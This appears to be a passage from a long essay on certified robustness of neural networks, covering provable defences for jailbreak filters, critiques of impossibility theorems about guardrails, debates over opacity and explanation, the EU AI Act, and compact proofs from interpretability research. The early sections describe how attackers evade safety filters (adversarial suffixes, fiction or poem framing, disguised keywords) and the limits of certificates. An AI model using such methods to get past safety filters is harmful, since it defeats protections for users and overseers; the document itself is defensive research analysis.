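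Checking more texts creates more chances for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of safe texts, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 21 safe texts 19% of the time. Some safe prompts also become harmful when shortened. "How do I make a bomb calorimeter?" is about a laboratory instrument, but without its last word it is about a bomb. To reduce false alarms, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to treat shortened versions of safe prompts as safe.

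Certifying against wider classes of attack takes more computation. A 30-token prompt requires 411 checks instead of 21 if the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, and about a billion if the attacker can scatter up to 20 tokens through the prompt. Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions that check only some of the texts, but these don't provide a certificate.

### Certificates for changed tokens

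More recent certificates cover changes within the request as well as text added to it. Chen and colleagues certify detectors that take a vote over many copies of a prompt, each with some tokens replaced at random. As with noisy images, the proof considers the least robust detector that fits the observed vote. For text, finding this detector is a version of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to fit the most value into a bag of limited size.

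For a detector based on GPT-4o, the average certified radius on AdvBench was 2.02 tokens. On average, an attacker could replace any two tokens of a harmful request and the vote would still classify it as harmful. For a detector based on Llama 3, the average was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a padded region set aside for a suffix. Both averages are well below 20 tokens, a common length for attack suffixes.

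Larger radii may not always be desirable. Chen and colleagues note that 20 added tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A detector that then changes its answer is correct. Long additions to a text often violate the assumption that no permitted change alters the right answer.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide tokens instead of replacing them. Their program keeps the application's instructions intact, runs the model on many random selections of the user's tokens, and takes a vote on whether to refuse. They also train the model to judge incomplete prompts. They assume the attacker cannot change the application's instructions, which is reasonable if the application adds them itself.

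The certificate rests on the selections that contain none of the changed tokens, since the attack cannot affect those votes. If the prompt has N tokens, the program keeps k, and the attacker changes R, the share of unaffected selections is

P₀ = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. The attacker can change at most a share 1 − P₀ of the votes. The leading answer therefore has to start with more than 1/2 + (1 − P₀) of them.

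Suppose the program keeps 5 of 20 tokens. One changed token leaves 75% of the selections unaffected, so the leading answer needs more than 75% of the votes. Two changed tokens leave 55% unaffected, and the leading answer needs about 95%. Three leave only 40%, so not even a unanimous vote is enough.

The condition in Cheng and colleagues' algorithm is too weak for a proof. It requires the lead to be more than 1 − 2P₀, whereas the argument above requires more than 2 − 2P₀. In the example with two changed tokens, 1 − 2P₀ is negative, so their algorithm would certify a vote of 51% to 49%. But the changed tokens appear in 45% of the selections, so the attacker might reduce the 51% to 6%. With the stricter condition, the method can provide valid certificates, but with smaller radii. Cheng and colleagues also call their certificate deterministic, though the program estimates the vote from a random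 sample, typically with 99.9% confidence.

Researchers have also started to work on certifying robustness across conversations, as in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026). But people also jailbreak models by presenting a request as fiction, writing it as a poem or drawing key words with punctuation marks. Nobody has exactly defined all the ways to disguise a request.

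### The claim that no set of guardrails is enough

Apostol Vassilev of NIST claims to prove, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2026), that some prompt will always get past an AI system's guardrails. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of the result, he states that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

The proof adapts a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which is related to Gödel's result that no fixed set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev considers the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite if prompts can have any length, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block. He then considers a checker, a program that accepts only valid proofs, and the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where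 x is a blocked prompt.

1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many blocked prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Suppose the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x. A program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first x for which it finds an accepted proof.
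3. This search program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. For n = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits. If n is large enough, the search program is much shorter than n bits.
4. But it outputs x, so the statement about x is false, although the checker accepted a proof of it. For large n, the checker therefore can't accept a proof of the statement for any x, even though the statement is often true.

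This shows that some facts about blocked prompts cannot be proved. But those facts concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter can detect it. Vassilev concludes from the theorem that some prompts will evade any policy, without explaining why that follows.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an organisation blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, and for some of them nobody can prove the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt. Yet a filter can enforce the policy without error by looking for the word. The search program in the proof also has to list the blocked prompts, so it already needs a way to recognise them.

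An attacker can ask about explosives without using the word. The organisation's written policy then fails to match what it wants to prevent, a serious problem that the theorem doesn't address. A filter can stop every harmful prompt by blocking all prompts, so a useful impossibility result must also require that the filter let harmless ones through.

Vassilev offers a second theorem for real language models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, but its proof has another gap. A program can always output a prompt by containing it, so if n is well above the maximum length, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is false for every x. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker accepts no proof of the statement, but the theorem requires the unprovable statement to be true. The argument can still work for smaller n, though it again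 concerns only the length of programs.

### Unlimited sets and bounded proofs

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove limits that do concern filters, though on a language model's outputs instead of its prompts. They assume that the model can produce any text of any length. They prove that a filter can then block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine in finite time whether an output breaks it. If the policy is undecidable, any filter that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

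Policies about what a program will do when it runs are often undecidable. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists. That is Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has proved or disproved.

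*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar result and a proof that no finite list of banned programs can include every member of an infinite dangerous set. But a single rule can cover an infinite set, as the ban on the word "bomb" does. An impossibility proof therefore needs more than the fact that there are infinitely many prompts and only finitely many guardrails.

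These theorems are compatible with certificates. Amer and colleagues study whether one filter can apply a policy correctly to every possible text, whereas a certificate for changed tokens shows only that the answer to one prompt stays the same throughout a bounded, finite set. In principle, a program could check every member of that set. This would take far too long for realistic sets, but erase-and-check and the vote over bands show that a proof can cover a huge set without listing its members.

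Erase-and-check guarantees that if the filter flags a request, adding up to 20 tokens won't get it through. This covers infinitely many prompts, since the original request can have any length and only the addition has a limit. The impossibility theorems don't rule out this guarantee because it doesn't depend on correctly deciding which requests are harmful, so it could still hold if every filter missed some harmful requests.

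Limiting output length or running time makes error-free checking possible, but it can still be impractical. Amer and colleagues prove that an error-free filter exists for outputs of any fixed maximum length, but there may be no practical way to find it. Pérez-Acle proves that with a time limit every rule about a program's behaviour becomes checkable, but for some programs an always-correct checker takes about as long as running the program for the whole period. The theorems about unlimited outputs don't show that errors are common. Amer and colleagues note that a filter may wrongly block infinitely many texts that hardly anyone will write.

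They also identify a class of harm that a system can prevent without error. If the harm is a specific action, such as deleting a file, a monitor can watch the running program and stop it just before that action. The monitor doesn't need to predict from the program's code what it will do, but the action has to be on a list, and the monitor has to be able to see and stop every action. Such a monitor gives no protection when the harm lies in the text itself, such as instructions for making a weapon.

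In the NIST announcement, Vassilev recommends that organisations keep searching for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails against those they find, and prepare to limit the damage when one succeeds. He wants attacks to take more resources than attackers have. His theorem doesn't establish the need for this advice, but the advice is sensible because the known certificates cover only a few of the ways to disguise a request. Within those limits, certificates can also make attacks harder. A filter with erase-and-check forces an attacker who relies on short added suffixes to find a request that the filter doesn't flag, or to use a different kind of attack.

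## Whether a guarantee refutes the charge that networks are black boxes

All the certificates described so far prove that a network's answer stays the same. Whether this refutes the charge that networks are black boxes depends on whether critics want guarantees or reasons for the network's answers, and on how much those reasons matter once there is good evidence that a system is reliable.

### A wrong diagnosis with a valid certificate

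Suppose a doctor photographs a mole that is a melanoma, and a classifier labels it "benign". The classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and "benign" scores 0.4 more than "melanoma", the only other class, so the certified radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28.

The certificate is still valid, so the doctor can conclude that neither tampering within that radius nor tiny errors in storing or sending the file caused the mistake.

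The doctor learns much less about a second photograph, because even slightly brighter light can change the picture by more than ten times the certified radius.

The certificate also doesn't show whether the label is right, which parts of the picture produced it, or whether the training data included any moles like this one. If the training photographs came from clinics where doctors laid a ruler beside the moles that worried them, the classifier may have learned to treat a ruler as a sign of melanoma. This doctor didn't use one. The certificate would still hold, because adding a ruler would change the picture by far more than 0.28.

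### Proofs against the belief that nothing can be guaranteed

Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the aircraft networks, and any one of these proofs refutes the popular claim that nobody can promise anything about a network because nobody can follow what it does. Their own complaint, in 2017, was weaker and concerned "the great difficulty in providing formal guarantees" about how networks behave.

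A defender of this view can also argue that people often wanted explanations because they were afraid the system would do something unexpected. A proof rules that out for a defined set of inputs, whereas a plausible explanation of past answers doesn't guarantee future behavior. If people wanted explanations only to get guarantees, they can now have the guarantees directly.

The certificate refutes the claim that nothing can be proved about deep networks, but it doesn't guarantee that the diagnosis is right, which is what the doctor and the patient want. Nobody can prove that, with or without the certificate, for the same reason that nobody can prove a picture shows a dog.

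Research on certification generally doesn't treat proofs as a replacement for explanations. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of the field, covers certification and explanation as separate topics and still refers to networks as black boxes.

### Opacity as a lack of reasons

If the charge is that people can't say why a network gives its answers, a proof of robustness doesn't contradict it. Most philosophical accounts of opacity are about this kind of ignorance.

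The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave an influential definition of opacity in a 2009 article on computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if nobody with that person's abilities could ever know them all. With the certificate, the doctor knows one more fact about the result but nothing more about the steps, which in a large network can include billions of additions and multiplications.

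Whether a guarantee refutes the charge depends largely on which steps count as relevant. Someone who only wants to know whether an attacker made a small change to the file could say that the certificate contains everything relevant. But the doctor wants to know whether the classifier responded to the mole or to the missing ruler, and the steps are relevant to that question.

In 2016, Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. Companies and governments keep them secret, most people can't read code, and even experts with full access struggle to match a calculation with thousands of variables to the way people reason. She illustrated the third with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A person might recognise a 9 by its closed loop and vertical stroke, but the units inside the network don't correspond to such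 parts.

Publishing the code would reduce secrecy, and education would help people to read it, but the doctor would still not know what the units in the mole classifier respond to. The certificate would not show this either, because the calculation behind it is the same whether a unit detects rulers, ragged edges or something nobody has a name for.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people call models interpretable without agreeing on what the word means. They may mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, that each part has a meaning people can state, or that the training procedure is well understood. Or they may only mean that someone can explain an answer afterwards, for example with a map of the pixels that most affected it.

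A robustness certificate provides none of these. Lipton also warned that simple models fail the same tests if they are large enough. One example is the fragile classifier described earlier, a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values. A one-line formula gives its certified radius, but nobody could keep 3,072 weights in mind or say what each is for.

In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel proposed a different division, into three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm the whole system carries out, and structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data.

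The owner of the mole classifier can read all its code and still lack functional transparency, because you can't tell from the code what the trained network has learned to look for. The certificate adds one fact about how the classifier behaves near one photograph. The certificate's validity may depend on run transparency, because of the rounding problems that Szász and colleagues exploited.

Rudin argues that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions if they can build an interpretable one. She distrusts explanations added afterwards because if a simplified account of a network matches it on 90% of inputs, the account is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are.

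She also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her main example is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts reoffending about as well as the proprietary program that US courts use. For images, she favours networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples. Such a classifier could show the doctor which stored moles it rated most similar, and the doctor could object that the resemblance is superficial. But the classifier would still measure similarity with many layers of calculation, so the doctor might not see why it rated two moles as similar.

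### Reliability without explanation

One can consistently hold that proofs refute the popular belief that neural networks can't have guarantees, and that certified networks are still opaque. The disagreement over how much this opacity matters is harder to resolve.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque computer simulation. Their position, computational reliabilism, applies an older theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone needs evidence that the process is reliable, even if nobody understands it. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence: verification and validation, which check the program's calculations and compare its results with the world; robustness analysis; a record of past successes and failures; and expert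 knowledge. Robustness analysis here means checking whether different models agree on a result, which has little to do with attacks.

Certification fits most naturally under verification. Certified accuracy is better evidence of reliability than the certified radius of a single answer, because a classifier that calls every mole benign has an unlimited certified radius.

Maya Krishnan made a related argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argued that the notion of interpretability is too unclear to support the demands people base on it, and that people usually want it in order to justify relying on an output, detect discrimination, or decide what to do when a person and a machine disagree. There are other ways to do these things. Testing on labelled data can justify reliance, and comparing outcomes between groups can reveal discrimination.

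Medicine gives this position some of its best support, because doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. They began to prescribe aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the 1970s. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades, and researchers still disagree about why. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials showed that many patients survived just as long after much smaller operations.

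In the mole case, a reliabilist would ask for error rates. Suppose a clinic tests the classifier on 1,000 moles, of which 50 are melanomas. The classifier certifies 800 as benign and is right about 790 of them. By that standard, the doctor who trusted the certified label was justified, though mistaken, because such labels are right almost 99% of the time.

But the 10 mistakes are missed melanomas, a fifth of the 50. If specialists working alone would miss 15, refusing to use the classifier because it gives no reasons would mean five more missed cancers per 1,000 moles. If specialists would miss only five, the clinic shouldn't use the classifier, however large its certified radii are.

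Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, accept that if AI systems come to outperform doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to follow the systems' verdicts. They think this creates a problem for medicine, because a doctor who can't understand the system can't discuss its reasoning with the patient, who then has less to go on when choosing a treatment.

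### Contesting decisions and meeting new kinds of input

A reliability figure describes a whole set of decisions, but a person who contests a decision is concerned with only one. If a doctor calls a mole benign because its border is regular and its colour even, a colleague can look at the photograph and disagree about the border. The statement "this system is right 99% of the time" gives the patient with the missed melanoma no similar reason to dispute, since it is true and applies equally to the 790 people who got the right answer. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, complains in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that obscure algorithms leave people "unable to challenge unfair, discriminatory, or erroneous decisions".

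This objection is weaker for diagnoses than for many other decisions. A biopsy can settle whether the mole is a melanoma without anyone knowing what the classifier based its answer on. No such test exists for a refused loan, because the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The applicant can only challenge the grounds for the refusal, and so needs to know what they were.

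Reliabilists also have to deal with new kinds of input. The clinic's figures apply only to photographs like the ones in its test. If the classifier relies on rulers and the clinic stops using them, more melanomas will go undetected. Somebody who knew about the rulers could predict this, but nobody could predict it from the earlier test results or the certificates. Certificates are just as valid on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. If somebody submits a photograph of a coffee cup, the classifier has to call it benign or melanoma, and the verifier may well certify the answer.

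In a well-known example that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, models trained on pneumonia patients' records learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have sent away people who needed that care. A neural network was the most accurate model in the comparison, but the researchers preferred models in which they could see the asthma rule and correct it.

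A reliabilist can answer that the models correctly predicted who dies under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use them for a different question. On this view, the remedy is to approve a system only for the tasks it has been tested on, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and then to retest it at each new site and monitor its results.

That is good advice, but it is hard to follow in the mole case. Monitoring requires correct diagnoses, and doctors seldom biopsy a mole they believe is benign, so a rise in missed melanomas could take years to show up. Understanding the classifier would help because it doesn't require waiting for errors, although somebody would still have to notice the rulers and realise they were a problem.

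Another difficulty is that doctors don't always act on a classifier's warnings. Suppose an opaque classifier correctly flags 40 of 50 melanomas, but doctors dismiss 10 of those warnings because they come without an explanation, and so treat only 30. An interpretable classifier that flags only 36 would do more good if doctors acted on 34 of those warnings. Reliabilists can account for this by testing the doctor and the classifier together. But the less accurate classifier may then do better, so they can't assume that the most accurate one is best for patients.

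### Separate duties in the EU's AI Act

European law treats robustness and explanation as separate requirements. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding who gets credit, and Annex III lists these uses. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, including the one on medical devices.

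Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It treats errors and faults under robustness, and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Adversarial examples count as deliberate attacks, and providers must take measures against them "where appropriate". A certificate could be one such measure, but the article doesn't require proofs.

A certificate against small attacks also helps little with the other half of the article. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial changes from natural ones such as distribution shift, in which the inputs a system receives differ from those it learned from. The clinic that stops using rulers is an example of a natural change.

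Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Recital 72 gives the reason as "concerns related to opacity and complexity". The instructions for use must state how accurate and robust the system was in testing, so a provider could report certified accuracy there. The instructions must also include, "where applicable", information that helps to explain the output, and reporting certified accuracy doesn't meet that separate requirement.

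Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer to explain a decision it made using the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider its effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. The deployer must then describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed Articles 13 and 15 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left Article 86 under the Act's general starting date.

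| Provision | Main demand | Annex III uses | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Article 13 | Transparency towards deployers | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Explanation to the person affected | From 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until then. Systems already on the market by the relevant date mostly stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

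The mole classifier would normally count as a medical device. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, notes that medical devices are still in the high-risk regime and have until 2 August 2028 to comply. From then on, the provider has duties on robustness and on transparency towards the doctor, although the amendment lets the Commission limit either duty where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection. The patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because Annex III lists emergency triage but not ordinary diagnosis. Someone refused a bank loan on the basis of a credit-scoring system's output would have that right.

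Lawmakers can separate two demands that are closely connected in practice, so a statute's layout is only modest evidence about what robustness and explanation are. The duties themselves are better evidence, because a provider could fulfil one and fail the other. A rule that flags every mole at least 6 millimetres wide is easy to explain, but a measurement error of a tenth of a millimetre can change the result. If the bank told the applicant that no small change to the application would have altered the refusal, this might be true, but the bank would still not have given the main elements of its decision.

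## Whether proving and understanding depend on each other

A provider can prove that a network is robust without being able to explain its answers. But people might need to understand a network before they can prove anything more ambitious about it, and they might learn something about how it works from a proof.

### Proofs without understanding

The certificates described so far do not require understanding the network. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, and bound calculation uses every weight but does not require knowing what any of them does.

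Some guarantees that don't use smoothing also need only queries. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) estimate what share of the changes in an attack class would alter the network's answer. Suppose a program tries 6,905 random changes and none alters the answer. If one in 1,000 changes did alter it, the chance of missing them all would be below 0.1%. This gives 99.9% confidence that the share is below one in 1,000. The researchers' tool took about 2,000 seconds on VGG-16, a network too large for a leading verifier of the time.

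This guarantee is weaker than a certificate because an attacker searches for the rare changes that work instead of picking them at random. But it applies to a large network that nobody has explained.

### Shorter proofs from a better explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wanted to prove how accurate a network is over all its possible inputs, not just near one of them. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, varying only the random seed. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

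The researchers then worked out how the networks do this. Each network has a single attention layer, which weights each number in the sequence and passes on a blend of them. A number's weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each increase of one in its value. For the sequence 10, 7, 3, 12, the network gives 12 about 92% of the weight and 10 about 8%, so the blend is mostly 12 and the network outputs 12.

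The simplest proof uses none of this. There are only 64⁴ possible sequences, about 17 million, so a program can run the network on every one and count the right answers. With sequences of 20 numbers, there would be more than 10³⁶, too many to check this way.

The explanation makes much shorter proofs possible. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters, and attention only blends them. Gross and colleagues use these facts to check only sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. Sequences with more values don't need a separate check, because the network is right on any such sequence if it is right on all the simpler ones that can be formed from its numbers.

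Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume that whatever the approximation leaves out does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every network. These are the average results for some of them:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
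| Check sequences with at most three values | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Approximate attention, with a cheap limit on the error | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much remains to be understood. It counts unexplained dimensions, the numbers somebody would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is correct. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but the accuracy they guaranteed was also lower.

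Knowledge of the network can help someone improve a proof by regrouping terms. If two parts of a network depend on the same number, finding the minimum of each part separately gives too loose a bound, for the same reason that interval bounds are loose. Someone who knows which number matters most to both parts can combine the parts before finding the minimum. In the table, this kind of regrouping doubles the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

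More faithful explanations also gave stronger guarantees. Some proofs approximate attention by its main pattern, in which larger numbers get more weight. These proofs guaranteed higher accuracy for networks where that pattern was more dominant, though even in the clearest case its dominance accounted for only about 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs seem both to require understanding and to provide it. Their evidence that short proofs require understanding is limited. The relation between proof length and unexplained dimensions partly follows from how those dimensions are counted. A proof that runs every sequence leaves a billion dimensions unexplained because there are 17 million sequences with 64 scores each, and running that many sequences also makes the proof long. Gross and colleagues also derived all the shorter strategies from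 one explanation, so the experiment can't rule out a short proof that doesn't use it. The proof that used no explanation gave the best guarantee. Understanding did make proofs shorter, which matters when the long proof is infeasible.

There is less evidence that proofs help people understand networks. One short proof still worked after the program replaced part of the network with an average, which confirmed that this part hardly varies. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

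### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to short proofs is the part of a network that looks like noise. Suppose a calculation contains 1,000 errors of size 0.01, each either positive or negative. If the signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.3 in size, but if they all match, it is 10. A proof has to allow for 10 unless somebody can show that the errors cannot all have the same sign.

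Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with attention. When they approximated the whole attention calculation at once, the error was small. Approximating each of its weight matrices separately takes less computation, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed no useful accuracy. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If they are right, people could understand a network's main mechanism and still have no short proof that it works. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of what typically happens.

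*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explores how to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in many layers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In principle, one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes.

The proof has to track the crosscoder's error from layer to layer. Each layer can multiply the error by its Lipschitz constant and also adds new error, so the bound quickly becomes too loose, as it does when Lipschitz constants are multiplied across the layers of an ordinary network. In tests on a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the crosscoder proof gave informative bounds within single layers of one type but none for the whole model.

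Some of the error arises because the proof treats each neuron as responding to a single feature. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of what reaches a neuron. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activity almost as well. This is progress, but still far from a useful proof about the whole model.

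### Proofs as tests of an explanation

Compact proofs may be more useful for checking explanations than for finding them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents these proofs as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works. A tight bound is evidence that the explanation is accurate, and a short proof is evidence that it is simple.

Researchers have needed such a test even for very small networks. They often study networks trained on group operations, such as working out the combined effect of two shuffles of a pack of cards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team published an explanation of these networks in 2023, another called it incomplete in 2024 and proposed a different one, and a third then showed that both had missed part of the structure.

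The third team's paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), turned its explanation into compact proofs. The proofs gave evidence that the explanation holds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to work the way it describes. Attempting the proofs could therefore reveal a wrong explanation, which a plausible account of a few neurons might not have done.

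A proof can also succeed without explaining how the network works. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) discusses networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. An earlier team had described one part of such a network by running it on every possible input. The description was accurate, but it was just a table of the network's behaviour. The length of a proof therefore matters to whether it shows understanding, as well as the accuracy it establishes.

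### Which inputs guarantee an answer

Robustness verifiers can also produce explanations of individual answers. In what Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev call formal explainable AI, an explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the network's answer, whatever values the other inputs take. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) limits how much the other inputs can change, so that a robustness verifier can check the guarantee.

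For example, the two-input network used earlier to illustrate bounds has the margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.5, and the input is (1, 0). With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, x₁ can range from 0 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 1.

1. The program asks a verifier whether the answer can change if x₂ stays at 0 and x₁ varies. Both ReLUs then give x₁, so they cancel and the margin is always 1.5. The answer can't change, so x₁ is not part of the explanation.
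2. The program next lets x₂ vary as well. At (1, −1) the margin is 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer changes. Since x₁ is still 1 there, keeping x₁ fixed would not have guaranteed the answer.
3. The explanation is therefore x₂ alone, and the verifier's counterexample, (1, −1), shows how a change in x₂ can flip the answer.

Each step is a robustness query in which some inputs stay fixed. The program makes one query per pixel, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 queries. The resulting set is minimal, meaning that no pixel can be dropped from it, but checking the pixels in another order might give a smaller set. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) reports that an improved version, VeriX+, produces smaller explanations and runs faster.

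Wu and colleagues found that the explanation for a handwritten 2 included dark background pixels as well as the white stroke. The classifier apparently relies on certain areas being empty, since extra strokes there could turn the 2 into a 0 or a 3.

But they don't describe the mechanism. A network with margin 2x₂ + 1.5 would get the same explanation at (1, 0), though it has no ReLUs and ignores x₁. The explanation shows only that x₁ can't affect the answer while x₂ stays at 0. In the original network, x₁ does matter once x₂ changes. The margin is 0.5 at (0, −1) and −0.5 at (1, −1).

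A formal explanation also adds nothing to a certificate at the same budget. At a budget of 0.7, the two-input network gives the same answer for every permitted input, so no input has to stay fixed and the explanation is empty. The explanation would also be empty for the photograph of the mole at its certified radius of 0.28. At a much larger budget, it might include the bare skin beside the mole. The doctor would learn that those pixels matter, but would still have to guess that the classifier's answer depends on whether a ruler is present.

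### Which parts of the network are enough

Researchers can apply the same procedure to the inside of a network. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. They often look for a circuit, a small set of parts that reproduces a particular behaviour on its own, and usually test it on sample inputs, much as attack algorithms test a defence.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier instead. The program switches off one part at a time, and α,β-CROWN checks whether the reduced network's scores stay close to the full network's for every input within the budget. If they do, the part stays off. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this took about 50 minutes per circuit, while testing on samples took a quarter of a second. The proved circuits had 19 filters on average and the sampled ones 16. But only 46.5% of the sampled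 circuits stayed close to the full network throughout the budget. On three other image tasks, the figure was between 9.5% and 27.6%.

Here a proof improves understanding because it rules out circuits that only appeared to match the network, but it may not identify the right one. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a network that always outputs x₂. One circuit in the network computes x₂ directly. Another has two parts, which compute x₁ and whether exactly one input is 1, and combines their results to get x₂. Both circuits match the network perfectly and neither has an unnecessary part, but they describe different calculations.

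### Robust networks and legible features

Robust training might also make networks easier to understand, even if nobody studies the proofs. Tsipras and colleagues plotted gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects a network's score. The plots look like noise for an ordinary image classifier but tend to show recognisable edges and outlines for an adversarially trained one.

Christian Etmann and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019, which is easiest to see for a linear classifier whose score is a weighted sum w·x. The gradient is then w, and the smallest ℓ2 change that flips the answer is

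|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the weights and the image. If the image has length 20 and the cosine is 0.01, a change of 0.2 is enough. If the cosine is 0.05, it takes a change of 1. For images of the same length, greater robustness therefore means that the weights look more like the image or its negative. In deep networks the relation is only approximate.

Also in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary networks rely on patterns that people can't see. They altered photographs very slightly so that a network would misclassify them, labeled each one with the wrong class the network chose, and trained a new network on them. A picture that looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". The new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. It must have learned from the tiny alterations, so these contain real information about the classes.

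Mangal and colleagues see adversarial examples as evidence of unsound concepts. A network is conceptually sound if it relies on features that people would accept as reasons for its answer. In a thought experiment by co-author Klas Leino, a network labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls may often appear with dogs, but no person would use one to tell a dog from a cat. An adversarial change means nothing to a person, yet it alters the network's answer, so the network must be relying on something people would not accept.

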